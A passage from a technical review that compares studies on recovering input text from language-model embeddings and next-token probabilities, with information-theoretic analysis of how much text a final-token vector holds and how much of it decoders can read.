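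| BERT-large, mathematical pages | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

Model size and training compute made little difference. The Llama model is 14 times as large as Badger's small transformers and was trained with over 1,000 times the compute, but at 512 tokens its score is only 0.3 percentage points higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama because 512 of its tokens probably contain more text to recover. *Language Mixers IV* gives an average of 3.92 characters per token for the small models' vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so 512 tokens cover about 2,000 characters. Llama's vocabulary is 16 times as large, so its tokens are probably longer.

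The share of tokens recovered correctly falls most between 16 and 64 tokens. For Llama, it drops from 34.8% to 11.2%, which is between five and six correct tokens at the shorter length and about seven at the longer. The count rises to 27 at 512 tokens, but a decoder could get most of those by guessing common tokens.

BERT's lead at 16 tokens may be partly an artefact. Its tokenizer normally adds a marker at each end of the input, while Llama's normally adds one only at the start. Badger's accuracy formula excludes padding but not these markers. If the inputs contained them, a decoder would get two of BERT's 16 positions (12.5%) right without recovering any text, compared with one of Llama's. At 512 tokens, BERT's two markers would make up only 0.4% of the positions.

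The mathematical pages gave far better results than the general web pages at every length. Badger had predicted this because mathematical pages vary less. The encoder was the same for both, so the difference must come from the texts. Predictable text is easier for the decoder to guess, so the better results don't show that BERT stores more of a mathematical page in its vector.

### Rep2Text from 8 to 256 tokens

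Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the input, using Wikipedia passages and embeddings from layer 10. They used Llama-3.1-8B as both encoder and decoder for the shorter passages, and Llama-3.2-3B for the longer ones. They ran the 3B model on 16-token passages too, so the two series can be compared at that length.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Names and attributes | Topic |
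|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

As the input grows from 8 to 64 tokens, ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in two-word sequences, falls by more than two-thirds, while the topic score falls by about an eighth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single vector loses most of a long text's exact wording but keeps its general subject.

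One 64-token example comes from an article about a record released in 1982, on which the singer used a false name to confuse audiences and the police. The decoder wrote about a band's first album on which the members used pseudonyms, and made up a guitarist who kept his real name because he alone had a driving licence. ROUGE-1 is only 0.21, but the topic score is 0.8. The decoder evidently recovered the quite specific topic of musicians with false names from the vector, but few of the details.

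ROUGE-1 stays at 0.30 when the length doubles from 128 to 256 tokens, probably because of common words rather than because the decoder keeps recovering a third of the text. Any two long English texts share many uses of "the", "of" and "and". The low ROUGE-2 fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran the random-pair control only on 16-token passages. Running it on 256-token passages would show how much of the 0.30 depends on the vector.

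Some long passages still come back almost complete. For a 64-token passage about the film *Rush Hour 2*, the decoder recovered the year, director, writer and one of the stars, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.84. It also correctly wrote that the first *Rush Hour* film came out in 1998, which isn't in the passage. That date must have come from the models' training. The names of the director and writer may have too, as with Phil LaMarr's date of birth.

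### Recovering prompts from next-token probabilities

In their published paper, Morris and colleagues report that their decoder recovered 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly from next-token probabilities, with a token F1 of 78 out of 100. The abstract on the conference website gives an exact recovery rate of 23% and a token F1 of 77 for "LLAMA-7B".

Exact recovery was much lower on prompts from other sources. Token F1 was 75 for programming prompts and 56 for conversational prompts that Anthropic had collected. Part of the loss comes from reconstructions that are too long. The conversational prompts averaged 18 tokens, while their reconstructions averaged almost 40. At those lengths, even a reconstruction containing every true token would have a token F1 of only about 62.

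The decoder recovered names and dates far less often than a reader would expect from its overall scores. Morris and colleagues inserted personal details from two sets of biographies into prompts and checked whether the decoder recovered each one. For the base version of Llama-2, it recovered 76% to 87% of countries, but only 3% to 6% of first names and about 1% of last names. In one of their ordinary examples, the decoder reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

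Much of the information about a prompt is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The 1,000 most likely tokens account for 98% of the total probability on average. But in a reduced version of the experiment, a decoder had a token F1 of 39 when it received only those probabilities and 60 when it received all of them. Morris and colleagues also replaced a word in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. The replacement still changed many of the bits that store the probabilities up to 100 tokens later, even where it hardly affected the prediction. The final vector can therefore contain information about an early word that hardly affects the next-token prediction, though a decoder may not be able to use such small differences.

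### PILS and the link to the final-token embedding

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on these results with a method called PILS. It relies on the fact that the probabilities reveal the embedding itself, apart from a fixed linear transformation. If h is the final-token embedding and wᵢ is the output vector for token i, the model computes the probability of that token as

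pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for another token j removes Z:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. For Llama-2 7B, h has 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 differences determine it if the weights are linearly independent. The other probabilities, almost 28,000, add no information. In practice, Nazir and colleagues use 100 extra tokens because some output vectors are nearly linearly dependent.

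When PILS uses the probabilities at only one step, it inverts the same kind of last-layer embedding as Badger does. With this input, it recovers 27.0% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly, with a token F1 of 77. Morris and colleagues got almost the same results from the full list of probabilities.

When Morris and colleagues projected the whole list into a single vector instead of unrolling it, BLEU fell from 38.5 to 4.1, which they attributed to lost information. But PILS also compresses the list into one vector and loses almost no information. The drop in the earlier work probably came from how the decoder learned to use the projection, although the vector was also much shorter than the one in PILS.

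PILS recovers much more text when it uses several generation steps. The target model starts answering the prompt, and PILS collects the probabilities before each new token. With 32 steps at test time, exact recovery from Llama-2 7B rises from 27% to 51%. On programming prompts to the chat version, PILS recovers 60% exactly with 64 steps, against 17% for the best earlier method. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they answer, and each new vector can also carry information from the whole prompt through attention. Only the one-step result therefore measures how much text can be recovered from a single embedding.

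Hidden system messages, which attackers may want most, are harder to recover. On two collections of them, PILS had token F1 scores of 38 and 34 before any training on similar messages. A later paper, *PTP* (2026), trains a model to write the prompt from its last token to its first, using only the text of the response instead of vectors.

### Why the results differ

Setting the experiments side by side shows how many things change at once.

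| | Parallel decoder | Rep2Text | One-step PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Small models up to Llama 1B | Models with 3 to 8 billion weights | Llama-2 7B |
| Layer | Last | Usually layer 10 | Last |
| Decoder | Writes all tokens at once | Writes one token at a time | Writes one token at a time |
| Texts | Web pages | Wikipedia | Instructions |
| Length in tokens | 16 to 512 | 8 to 256 | Up to 64 |
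| Main measure | Token accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Exact match, token F1 |

Input length is the best-tested difference between the studies. Shortening the input from 512 to 16 tokens raises Badger's result for Llama from 5% to 35%, which closes most of the gap to Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 of 0.45 to 0.64. Neither study changed length alone, since Badger's decoders saw fewer long texts per step and Rep2Text's adapter grew with the passage, but these other changes are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Length also helps explain the high recovery of prompts, which averaged only 21 words in the largest training collection, although the limit was 64 tokens.

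The relative gap between the two studies is wider at 256 tokens, with 6% to 7% for Badger and 0.30 for Rep2Text, so length can't be the only cause of the gap.

**The measure** probably explains much of the remaining difference, but neither study scored the same reconstructions with both token accuracy and ROUGE-1. The *Rush Hour 2* passage shows how large the effect can be. The reconstruction calls the film a "buddy cop action comedy" where the original has "action comedy", and the two extra words push most of the later ones out of place. If each word counts as one token, only 13 of the 49 words are in the right position, so token accuracy would be 27%, although ROUGE-1 is 0.84. Such shifts are more likely in longer texts. A parallel decoder might avoid some of them because it is trained to get each position right, so this example doesn't show how much Badger's scores would rise under ROUGE-1.

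The corpus affects how much text is recovered. BERT scores 72% on 16-token mathematical texts, 32 percentage points more than on general web pages. That difference is larger than the one between Badger and Rep2Text at the same length. Wikipedia is probably easier than general web text because it has many standard openings, but this is untested.

The prompt experiments used an even more uniform corpus. About 1.8 million of the 2.3 million prompts came from one collection, and Morris and colleagues held out a random 1% for testing. Some test prompts may therefore closely resemble training prompts, which would make exact recovery easier. The drop in exact recovery on prompts from other sources supports this explanation but can't confirm it, because those prompts also differ in subject and length.

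Zhao and colleagues also changed the corpus, applying Wikipedia-trained decoders to medical notes. With Mistral-7B as the encoder and a limit of 32 tokens, ROUGE-1 fell only from 0.41 to 0.37, but token F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Badger retrained the decoder for the mathematical pages, so only the test by Zhao and colleagues measures how well a decoder handles text unlike its training data.

**Encoder size** has little effect on recovery in the available tests. Morris and colleagues inverted four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, and token F1 stayed between 59.8 and 60.2. Results also differed little between Rep2Text's two Llama encoders and between Badger's small and large models.

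The effect of layer choice has only been partly tested. Late layers scored lower than middle ones in three of the four Rep2Text encoders, so Badger's use of the last layer may lower recovery for some models. Using the last layer can't be the main reason for a figure as low as 5%, because one-step PILS also uses it and recovers more than a quarter of its prompts exactly.

The largest untested difference between these studies is the type of decoder. *Language Mixers IV* suggests that generating a whole text in one pass may be harder to learn than generating one token at a time, but none of the studies trained both kinds of decoder on the same causal embeddings.

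Recovering much of the wording doesn't require a very large decoder. In the closest comparison between two autoregressive decoders, Zhao and colleagues trained Vec2Text's first stage, which uses a language model with 0.2 billion weights, on the same kind of embeddings as Rep2Text, which pairs a trained adapter with a frozen 14-billion-weight decoder. On Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens, Rep2Text scored 0.36 on ROUGE-1 against Vec2Text's 0.37 with Llama embeddings, and 0.41 against 0.38 with Mistral embeddings. Rep2Text had a clearer advantage in token F1, scoring 0.39 against 0.29 with Llama and 0.42 against 0.31 with Mistral.

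Among smaller decoders, size does seem to matter. When Morris and colleagues enlarged theirs from 60 million to 738 million weights, token F1 on prompts of up to 16 tokens rose from 60 to 68. All of these decoders started from pretrained language models, unlike Badger's, which could account for part of Badger's lower recovery. Training a pretrained autoregressive decoder on the same 512-token texts would show how much.

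## What the recovered fraction says about stored information

If a decoder recovers 5% of a text, the vector may hold little else about the text, or it may hold the whole text and the decoder failed to extract the rest. A low enough decoder loss proves that the vector holds information about the text, but if the loss is high, the vector could hold any amount.

### A lower bound from the decoder's loss

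Suppose someone draws a text x at random from a large collection. The uncertainty about which text it is, called the entropy H(x), is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of drawing that text. Knowing the vector e reduces the uncertainty to H(x | e), the average of −log p(x | e). The size of the reduction is the information that the vector carries about the text, also called the mutual information:

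I(x; e) = H(x) − H(x | e)

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(x | e), but the decoder provides its own estimate of them, q(x | e). Let C be its cross-entropy over whole texts, which is the average of −log q(x | e). For each text,

−log q(x | e) = −log p(x | e) + log [p(x | e) / q(x | e)]

Averaging both sides gives

C = H(x | e) + K

Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so C is at least as large as H(x | e), and therefore

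I(x; e) ≥ H(x) − C

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound for probes, which predict a property such as a word's part of speech rather than the text.

For a text of n tokens, C is n times the loss per token. With an autoregressive decoder, the loss has to be measured with teacher forcing, because the product of each token's probability given the true earlier tokens is exactly q(x | e). Teacher forcing is correct here, although it would inflate a score for generated text. The loss also has to be measured on held-out texts, because a decoder can memorise its training texts.

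Four equally likely texts, for example, have an entropy of 2 bits. If a decoder always gives the true text a probability of 1/2, C is 1 bit, so the vector must carry at least 1 bit. A worse decoder that gives every text a probability of 1/4 has a C of 2 bits, so the bound falls to zero. The vector is the same in both cases and may carry the full 2 bits. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. For inversion, this means using the decoder with the lowest held-out loss.

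### The unknown entropy of text

The bound requires H(x), and nobody knows the true entropy of web pages or Wikipedia passages. The obvious substitute is the loss of a language model that predicts the same texts without the vector. But a language model's loss also exceeds the true entropy, by its own divergence K′. Using it in place of H(x) gives

estimate = I(x; e) + K′ − K

The result is no longer a lower bound. It is too high if the language model's error is larger than the decoder's, and too low if it is smaller. Pimentel and colleagues have the same problem when they estimate how much more information one representation carries than another. Their estimate can be negative even when the true difference can't be.

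With a parallel decoder, the bound is often useless. One of Badger's models predicts the next token of web text with an entropy ratio of 0.684, or about 2.85 nats per token, so the entropy of such text is probably no higher than that. The parallel decoder for the causal transformer has a loss of 6.21 nats. Subtracting that loss from the entropy gives a negative number, which proves nothing about the vector. The result is also negative for the transformer autoencoder's fresh decoder, which has a loss of 2.94 even though it gets a third of the tokens right. Only the mixer autoencoder's decoder, with a loss of 0.435, gives a clearly positive result. That autoencoder's vector carries an estimated 1,800 bits about each 512-token text.

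Parallel decoders do badly on this test because they predict each token independently. In the earlier example, the vector leaves "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. At best, a parallel decoder gives each candidate token a probability of 1/2, so the correct pair gets a probability of 1/4 and the cross-entropy is 2 bits. Its K is still 1 bit, even though it has extracted all the information in the vector about the text.

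### Counting tokens above a baseline

A simpler way to judge Badger's results is to count the tokens the decoder recovers beyond those it could guess. Untrained encoders give an accuracy of 4.67%, which is probably the share of the most common token. With Llama 1B and 16-token texts, the decoder gets 34.8% right, so the count is 16 × (0.348 − 0.0467), or about 4.8 tokens. The table repeats the calculation for the other lengths and encoders.

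| | 16 tokens | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, accuracy | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 1B, tokens above baseline | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, tokens above baseline | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| BERT-large, tokens above baseline | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Llama's accuracy falls to less than a sixth of its starting value, but the number of tokens recovered above the baseline falls only by a third. That number hardly changes for Qwen. The decoder seems to recover about the same small number of tokens from a text of 16 tokens as from one of 512, so the percentage falls mostly because the text gets longer. The number may stay similar because the decoder mainly recovers the last few tokens, but Badger doesn't report accuracy by position.

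The baseline is a weak point of this calculation because it comes from 512-token texts and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000, and its most common token may be more or less frequent. Raising the baseline by half a percentage point would hardly affect the 16-token figure but would lower the 512-token figure by 2.6 tokens, leaving Llama with less than one token. If the inputs contained the special markers that tokenizers add, those would account for about one of Llama's tokens and about two of BERT's at every length. A constant-vector run for each model and length would provide a matching baseline.

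### Forty bits from sixteen tokens

Zhao and colleagues report losses that allow a rough estimate in bits. In their random-pair control, the training loss was 3.078 nats per token, compared with 1.329 for the correct pairs. Treating the random-pair loss as the entropy of the text gives

16 × (3.078 − 1.329) = 28 nats, or about 40 bits per passage

Forty bits are enough to pick one text out of a trillion equally likely ones. They would identify only two or three tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, but ordinary language is much more predictable, so the same number of bits can identify a longer text. By the same estimate, a whole passage contains about 71 bits, so the decoder recovers more than half of them from the vector.

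Zhao and colleagues train with label smoothing but don't say whether their reported losses include it, which affects the calculation. If they do, smoothing alone would keep both losses above about 1.15 nats. This minimum largely cancels in the subtraction, so correcting for smoothing would raise the estimate only from 40 bits to about 44. However, it would reduce how much of the passage remains unknown from about 31 bits to about 6. A decoder with only 6 bits unknown should get most of the words right, yet Rep2Text's token F1 in this test was 0.477. The reported losses therefore probably leave smoothing out, although the decoder may do better on its training passages than on the test passages.

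Other problems make the figure uncertain by more than a few bits. Both losses were measured during training, where the adapter can memorise some of the pairs. The random-pair loss is also a language model's loss, not the true entropy of the text. If a better model predicted these passages at 2.5 nats per token, the estimate would fall to 27 bits. The safest reading is that the vector carries a few tens of bits that this decoder can use.

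### Why different texts get different vectors

These estimates depend on what particular decoders can recover, but a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* implies that the embedding itself identifies the whole text. The theorem states that two different texts have different final-token embeddings in the last layer of a causal transformer, with probability one over the model's random initial weights. It covers every text that fits in the model's context, not just the texts in a dataset.

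The proof starts with two different texts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r(s; θ) is the final-token embedding of s. The components of a transformer, such as attention and normalisation, are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that each can be written as a power series around every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives a real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

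One setting of the weights that separates the two texts is enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. If their last tokens differ, the weights can pass the last token's vector through to the output. If the texts first differ at an earlier position, one attention head can copy information from that position to the end. The weights that make s and s′ collide therefore have zero volume, and random starting weights have zero probability of being among them. There are only finitely many pairs of texts up to a given length, so the probability that any of them collide is also zero.

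Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. This is because each step is also a real-analytic map. Except on a set of weights with no volume, it can stretch and bend regions of weight space but can't flatten them to zero volume.

Real models don't meet all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, including training on small batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam and to every layer, which matters for Rep2Text because it usually reads a middle layer. The extension doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common. Neither version covers BERT, where attention runs in both directions, or masked mixers, though a similar argument may work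 for them.

A designer can also create collisions on purpose. If two tokens have the same entry in the model's token table, swapping one for the other doesn't change the final-token embedding. Two identical position vectors can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress all other information about position. Random starting weights and ordinary training have zero probability of producing either case.

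### Looking for collisions

Because of these gaps between the theorem and practice, Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile, and compared the final-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion. No pair in any model or layer was less than 0.000001 apart, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.62 in the last.

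This test is easy because randomly chosen texts are usually very different. For a harder test, the researchers took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3-1B. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs for each model, but that number fits only Gemma's vocabulary. GPT-2's much smaller vocabulary gives about 13 billion.

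The searches cover a tiny part of all possible texts, so they support the theorem's conclusion for trained models without proving it. The distances found between vectors are also large enough that someone with a list of candidate texts could run each one through the model and recognise the right one by its vector. Reconstructing a text without a list is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues describe recovery from the final vector alone as possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. Their algorithm, SipIt, needs the vectors at all positions.

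### What rounding changes

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so some texts must share a vector. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible token sequences than vectors. However, nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and a 512-token text needs only about 8,700 bits.

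von Strauss works out how much rounding a set of texts can tolerate. If m is the distance between the two closest vectors, moving every vector by less than m/2 can't make any of them coincide. Rounding each of d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector by at most √d · δ/2, so it is safe whenever

δ < m / √d

Von Strauss found no collisions among up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either in the 16-bit format the model ran in or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but such models can still produce vectors that differ only slightly. Rounding the vectors themselves removes those small differences.

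Some texts have nearly identical final-token vectors even without coarse rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that repeating the last token of a sequence can change the final-token vector by an arbitrarily small amount if the sequence is long enough and the influence of position fades with distance. They tested Gemma-7B on prompts containing a string of ones, with and without one extra digit. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. With varied digits, this happened only in longer strings. When the model had to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

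This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because vectors can become arbitrarily close without being equal. It shows that a long repetitive text may become impossible to identify once the computer rounds its vector. Rounding seems to matter little on ordinary text, since Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between vectors in GPT-2 grew with text length at first and then levelled off. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain why Badger's decoder recovers only 5% of a web page.

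### Three senses of "invertible"

Badger concludes that causal language models retain "not very much" input information. But for a causal transformer in exact arithmetic, the theorem implies that the vector carries all of the text's information in Shannon's sense. If every text has its own vector, knowing the vector leaves no uncertainty about the text, so H(x | e) is zero and I(x; e) equals H(x).

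The two answers are compatible because they concern two of the three kinds of invertibility that Badger's paper distinguishes. The theorem shows that different texts have different vectors, but not that anyone can find and run an inverse with a reasonable amount of compute.

The theorem also doesn't make language models invertible in the strict sense, where every possible output must come from exactly one input. Models fail that test partly because components such as normalisation can turn two different vectors into the same one. A finite number of texts also can't produce every point in a continuous space, so most vectors don't correspond to any text. The theorem doesn't change either fact, because it covers only finite sets of texts made of real tokens, not arbitrary input vectors.

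Badger's experiments test practical invertibility, and "not very much" is a fair answer in that sense. But Badger also describes the entropy ratio as the fraction of the input's information that the embedding contains. That is harder to defend because, by the theorem, this fraction is one for every causal transformer in the experiments, whatever the decoder's loss.

For the same reason, the theorem can't explain why one model is much easier to decode than another. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". The theorem applies equally to a transformer with random weights, a causal model and an autoencoder. Total information is therefore the same for all three, although decoders recover 4.67% of tokens from the random transformer (apparently by guessing), 5% from the causal model and 33.5% from the autoencoder.

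### Readable information

Pimentel and colleagues ran into a similar problem with probes in 2020. They assume that every embedding is unique, so the sentence can in principle be recovered from its embeddings. The model also computes those embeddings from the sentence. By the data-processing inequality, computing on data can't add information about anything else, so the sentence and its embeddings must carry the same information about any linguistic property. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a more precise definition of how easy information is to extract.

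*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers such a definition. Its example is an intercepted encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it and learn the sender's plans, so in the ordinary sense it carries as much information as the original, but a reader with limited computation learns almost nothing from it.

Their measure depends on a set V of allowed predictors, such as all parallel decoders of a given size. Let H_V(x) be the lowest cross-entropy that any of them can reach without the vector, and H_V(x | e) the lowest they can reach with it. The usable information is

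I_V(e → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | e)

Usable information equals the mutual information if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. For a realistic V, it can be far lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can happen when a representation encodes something in a highly nonlinear form.

In an inversion experiment, the constant-vector run estimates L₀, the decoder's loss per token without the vector, and the ordinary run estimates L, its loss per token with the vector. For an input of n tokens, the readable information is about n(L₀ − L). The baseline ratio, 1 − L/L₀, expresses this as a fraction of the information the decoder lacked without the vector. Both figures are estimates because training may not find the best decoder in the set, as Badger's copying experiment showed.

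Readable information can increase without any change to the vector's total information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message adds no information but makes the message usable. In inversion, unrolling similarly adds no information about the text but gives a transformer decoder inputs it can work with. More training data can also increase readable information, as it did with Rep2Text, while the encoder and its vectors stay the same. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes this dependence on data in its measure of information.

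Xu and colleagues also show that their measure depends on direction, so it captures the asymmetry of the functions used in cryptography, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A language model may be similar, since it turns a text into a vector in one pass, but nobody has published an equally quick way to recover the text from the final vector alone.

Estimates of readable information in bits aren't comparable between different kinds of decoder. With the untrained encoder's loss as L₀, the estimate for Badger's causal transformer is 512 × (6.643 − 6.214) ≈ 220 nats, or about 317 bits. This is nearly eight times the estimate for Rep2Text, even though Badger's decoder recovers only about two more tokens from the trained encoder than from an untrained one.

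Part of the explanation is that the formula can count the same information many times when the decoder is parallel. In the example with the two cities, identifying the city provides 1 bit of information. Without the vector, a parallel decoder has 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the two tokens. The vector removes both, so the formula gives 2 bits. Similarly, the information that a web page is about cooking slightly improves a parallel decoder's predictions at hundreds of positions. An autoregressive decoder already gets much of this information from the earlier tokens, so the formula attributes less of it to the vector.

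A claim about recoverable information should name the type of decoder, its training data and its compute. Stated this way, Badger's main result is that a parallel decoder trained for about a day on one H100 can recover only a few tokens' worth of a 512-token web page from a causal model's final vector, though a better decoder might recover much more.

### Whether the model uses what the decoder reads

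Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the model uses the text in its final vector. The decoder learns to use any information that helps it rebuild the text, whether or not that information affects the model's predictions. In the extreme case of an untrained transformer, the final vector almost surely identifies the whole text, but the model hasn't learned to use that information. The losses for Badger's untrained mixer suggest that a decoder may be able to read some of it.

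The model's last layer computes next-token probabilities from the whole vector, so almost any difference between two vectors will change some of those probabilities. But the synonym test by Morris and colleagues showed that the change can be too small to affect the prediction much. A decoder may still be able to use the difference between the vectors to recover an early word.

A model may still use text that a decoder reconstructs poorly from the final vector. As a causal transformer continues a text, it can attend to the vectors at earlier positions, so it may correctly repeat a name from the first sentence even if no decoder can find that name in the final vector.

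To test whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes. A reconstruction score can't replace this test, because the decoder only reads the vector and changes nothing in the model.

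## Whether the training objective or the size of the vector limits recovery

Badger attributes the low recovery from causal models to their training objective. Another possible explanation is that one vector is too small to hold a long text.

### The argument from the next-token objective

Badger argues that a causal model gains nothing by encoding the text in a single vector, because predicting one token normally requires only a few of the earlier ones and the model has access to the whole input at every step.

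Badger also argues more formally that next-token prediction can't be inverted because it maps many texts to the same token. This adds little, because the vector used to predict the token can still differ for every text, as the injectivity theorem implies.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, provide evidence on the first premise. They showed three language models only the end of texts of up to 7,000 tokens, starting with the last 32 tokens and adding more until the model confidently predicted the true next token. In 75% to 80% of cases, 96 tokens or fewer were enough. Most predictions are therefore local, but the test can't show that a handful of tokens is enough, because the shortest window was 32. It also included only cases the model got right with the full text, which probably excluded many harder cases.

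The premise holds less well for the full set of next-token probabilities. When Vakilian and colleagues required the shorter text to reproduce those probabilities closely, many cases needed a much longer window, and some needed nearly the whole text. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so it somewhat favors a final vector that depends on distant words.

Short inputs are also hard to explain by the training objective. Badger's decoder recovers only about 35% of a 16-token text from Llama 1B, although all 16 tokens are close to the prediction, so distance can't explain why it misses the rest. If the training objective is the limit, prediction must require only some of the 16 tokens, or only their general sense. Badger's decoders recover three to seven tokens above the baseline at every length, which fits the first possibility. But a vector with room for only a few tokens would produce the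 same pattern.

One objection to the second premise is that attention brings information from every earlier token into the last position, so the final vector may contain far more than the prediction needs. In the middle layers, later positions also use these vectors, so training can favor storing text in them. But the model uses the last layer's output only to compute the next-token probabilities. Badger's argument is therefore strongest for the last layer, which Badger inverts, and weaker for the middle layers that Rep2Text usually reads.

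Badger's memory models test the second premise by hiding earlier text from the decoder. Each model splits a 1,024-token text into four 256-token chunks. An encoder turns each earlier chunk into one vector, and the decoder predicts the current chunk from those vectors and the chunk's own preceding tokens. If causal models leave text out of their vectors only because they can still attend to it, these encoders should store much more. But after training on next-token prediction alone, their vectors were not substantially easier to invert than those of ordinary causal models.

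*Language Mixers IV* reports that the vectors still substantially improved prediction, and that the mixer version learned almost as much per training step as a model that saw the full text. One vector can apparently hold most of the information in a chunk that is useful for prediction, even when the chunk's wording can't be recovered from it. This supports the first premise and suggests that the second matters less.

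A decoder can fail to recover a text even from a vector that almost completely determines it, as another experiment in *Language Mixers IV* shows. An encoder saw a whole 512-token text, including the tokens still to be predicted, and passed one vector to an autoregressive decoder trained alongside it. The decoder's loss fell to about 0.1 nats per token, which leaves at most about 74 bits of uncertainty about the whole text. Badger then froze the encoder and trained a parallel decoder on its vectors, but that decoder's loss was 4.93 nats per token.

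A related test with an autoregressive decoder also supports Badger's conclusion. The decoder received vectors from various frozen encoders, and vectors from a rather poor autoencoder, with a loss of 3.5, helped it far more than vectors from a causal model did. Causal vectors are therefore harder for both parallel and autoregressive decoders to use.

### How many bits fit in a vector

At 16 bits per number, a vector can hold far more bits than it takes to encode a text. A causal model in *Language Mixers IV* predicts web text with a loss of about 2.6 nats (3.75 bits) per token, so a 512-token text probably has at most about 1,900 bits of entropy.

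| | Bits |
|---|---|
| 16-token web text | about 60 |
| 512-token web text | about 1,900 |
| Vector of 512 numbers (Badger's small transformers) | 8,192 |
| Vector of 1,024 numbers (Badger's mixers) | 16,384 |
| Vector of 2,048 numbers (Llama 1B) | 32,768 |

Llama's tokens each cover somewhat more text than the small models' tokens, but its vector could still hold a 512-token text more than ten times over. It could hold a 16-token text several hundred times over, so the vector's size can't explain why the decoder recovers only a third of a text that short.

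A network can't use all of a vector's raw capacity, because some differences between numbers may be too small for a decoder to use. *Language Mixers IV* tested this on an encoder and decoder that were trained together. Rounding the vector between them to 8 bits per number raised the loss from 2.13 to 2.47. After training with a little random noise added near the vector, the same rounding raised the loss only from 2.420 to 2.423. Even at 8 bits per number, the smallest vector in the table has enough bits to store a 512-token text twice.

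Vector size does matter when the vector is very small. *Language Mixers IV* reports that autoencoders train much worse once the vector has fewer dimensions than the text has tokens. None of Badger's inversion tests on causal models used a vector that small.

### Autoencoders with vectors of the same size

Badger's comparison of small transformers is the most direct test of the two explanations. The causal model and the autoencoder have the same architecture and vector size, and their encoders differ only in training objective. On 512-token texts, a fresh decoder correctly recovered about 172 tokens from the autoencoder's vector but only about 26 from the causal model's, so the vector's size can't explain the gap.

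The autoencoders show signs of a limit. With their original decoders, transformer autoencoders recovered about 244 tokens of a 256-token text (95.4%) and about 222 of a 512-token text (43.3%), as would happen if the vector could hold no more. Mixers, whose vectors are twice as large, recovered 99.6% and 92%. The transformer autoencoders' limit might come from their training rather than from the vector, but either way it is far above what a decoder recovers from a causal model.

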